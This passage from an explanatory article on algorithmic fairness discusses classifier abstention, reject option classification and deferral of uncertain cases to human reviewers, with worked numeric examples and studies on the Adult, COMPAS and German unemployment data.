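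Small groups are at particular risk of having decisions withheld or changed if the uncertainty score reflects how much data the model has about them. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) sort the people in the Adult dataset into sets with identical recorded features. They find that 37% of non-white people belong to sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. If nobody in a set of three has a high income, a simple Bayesian estimate of the chance that the next person does is 1 in 5. For a set of 100, it is 1 in 102. A confidence threshold could therefore withhold a prediction for someone in the smaller set but not the larger one, even though the observed rate is zero in both.

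Their classifier relies on broader groups when a set is too small to determine its label. It abstains only when the evidence rules out both possible labels for a set, for example when exactly 50 of 100 identical people are positive. In the terms of the earlier sections, it abstains because of aleatoric uncertainty and tries to resolve epistemic uncertainty. It was more accurate than the standard classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, but its accuracy was measured only on the people it classified.

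A developer can also control coverage directly. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) adjusts a trained classifier to be as accurate as possible while meeting limits on both group disparity and the abstention rate. This deals with unequal coverage, but someone still has to decide the withheld cases.

### Changing decisions near the threshold

Reject option classification gives everyone a decision, but changes some of the uncertain ones in favour of the disadvantaged group. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, base it on a model of how biased decisions arise. In this model, a decision maker scores each person on merit, then adds a small amount $b$ for members of the favoured group or subtracts it for everyone else. This adjustment changes the outcome only for people close to the threshold.

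Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.05. An applicant from the disadvantaged group with a merit score of 0.53 is scored 0.48 and refused, while one with a merit score of 0.80 is scored 0.75 and still accepted. The correction treats scores between 0.45 and 0.55 as uncertain. It accepts applicants from the disadvantaged group in that band and refuses those from the favoured group, which in this example exactly reverses the bias.

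The rule is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.45 for one group and 0.55 for the other. It is therefore a restricted form of the separate thresholds in the FairlyUncertain table, which don't have to be equally far from 0.5. Kamiran and colleagues also propose a version that does depend on disagreement between models, because it changes decisions on which an ensemble isn't unanimous.

The argument for looking near the threshold may fail because a classifier learns from past decisions without access to the merit scores behind them. As with the manager's ratings earlier, a classifier that can infer people's group may learn a consistent bias and predict the biased decisions with near certainty, even if the bias affects only applicants with merit scores between 0.50 and 0.55. Those applicants would then fall outside the uncertain band.

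Kamiran and colleagues report that their methods outperformed earlier ones on four real datasets. But they measure discrimination by the difference in favourable outcomes between groups, which the rule changes directly, and accuracy by agreement with the biased labels. They also say that the law bars using protected attributes in prediction, although the direction in which the rule changes an outcome depends on the person's group.

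### Passing uncertain cases to people

In *Uncertainty-aware predictive modeling for fair data-driven decisions*, Kaiser, Kern and Rügamer (2022) propose giving uncertain cases to human experts. Their example is a German employment office that wants to identify people at risk of being unemployed for more than a year. The system classifies a person automatically if the predicted risk is below $\delta$ or above $1-\delta$, and otherwise passes the case to a caseworker.

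The models were trained on 86,692 periods of unemployment that began in 2015 and tested on 89,710 from 2016. When the models decided every case, accuracy was lowest for non-German women. As more cases were referred to caseworkers, the groups' accuracies moved somewhat closer together, though non-German men and women were referred at different rates. The model of unemployment duration also estimated more variable outcomes for non-German citizens, in addition to longer expected durations.

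Accuracy is misleading here because only 12.8% of the test cases ended in long-term unemployment. Predicting that nobody would become long-term unemployed would be right 87.2% of the time, and Kaiser and colleagues say that their models struggled to identify those who would. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people have a predicted risk below 0.2, nobody has one above 0.8, and 60 of the 800 become long-term unemployed. The automatic decisions for the 800 are 92.5% accurate, but they wrongly classify all 60 as low risk, and no caseworker reviews those files.

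The final disparity also depends on the caseworkers, whose decisions the study didn't measure. In the original lender example, 20% of group A's negative cases and half of group B's were uncertain. If human reviewers had a false positive rate of 0.30 on these cases for both groups, the overall false positive rates would be 0.10 for group A and 0.175 for group B. The gap would shrink only from 0.105 to 0.075, because a larger share of group B's negative cases would still go to human review, the less accurate part of the process.

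Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that standard deferral methods can send people a disproportionate share of cases from rare classes. They then gave 226 participants deferred cases with different class balances and found that an imbalance could lead to worse decisions. The classes weren't demographic groups, but the study shows why testing reviewers on an ordinary mix of cases may not reveal how well they judge deferred ones.

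The law may also treat the two routes differently. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse hypothetical credit and reoffending systems under UK law. They argue that a neutral uncertainty threshold can still lead to unlawful discrimination if it sends one group to slower and less consistent manual review more often. They prefer to show the prediction with a warning flag, which is more likely to count as proportionate under the Equality Act 2010 because the reviewer keeps the information. The flag may not lead to better decisions, because reviewers often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong. Sargeant and colleagues leave this question open.
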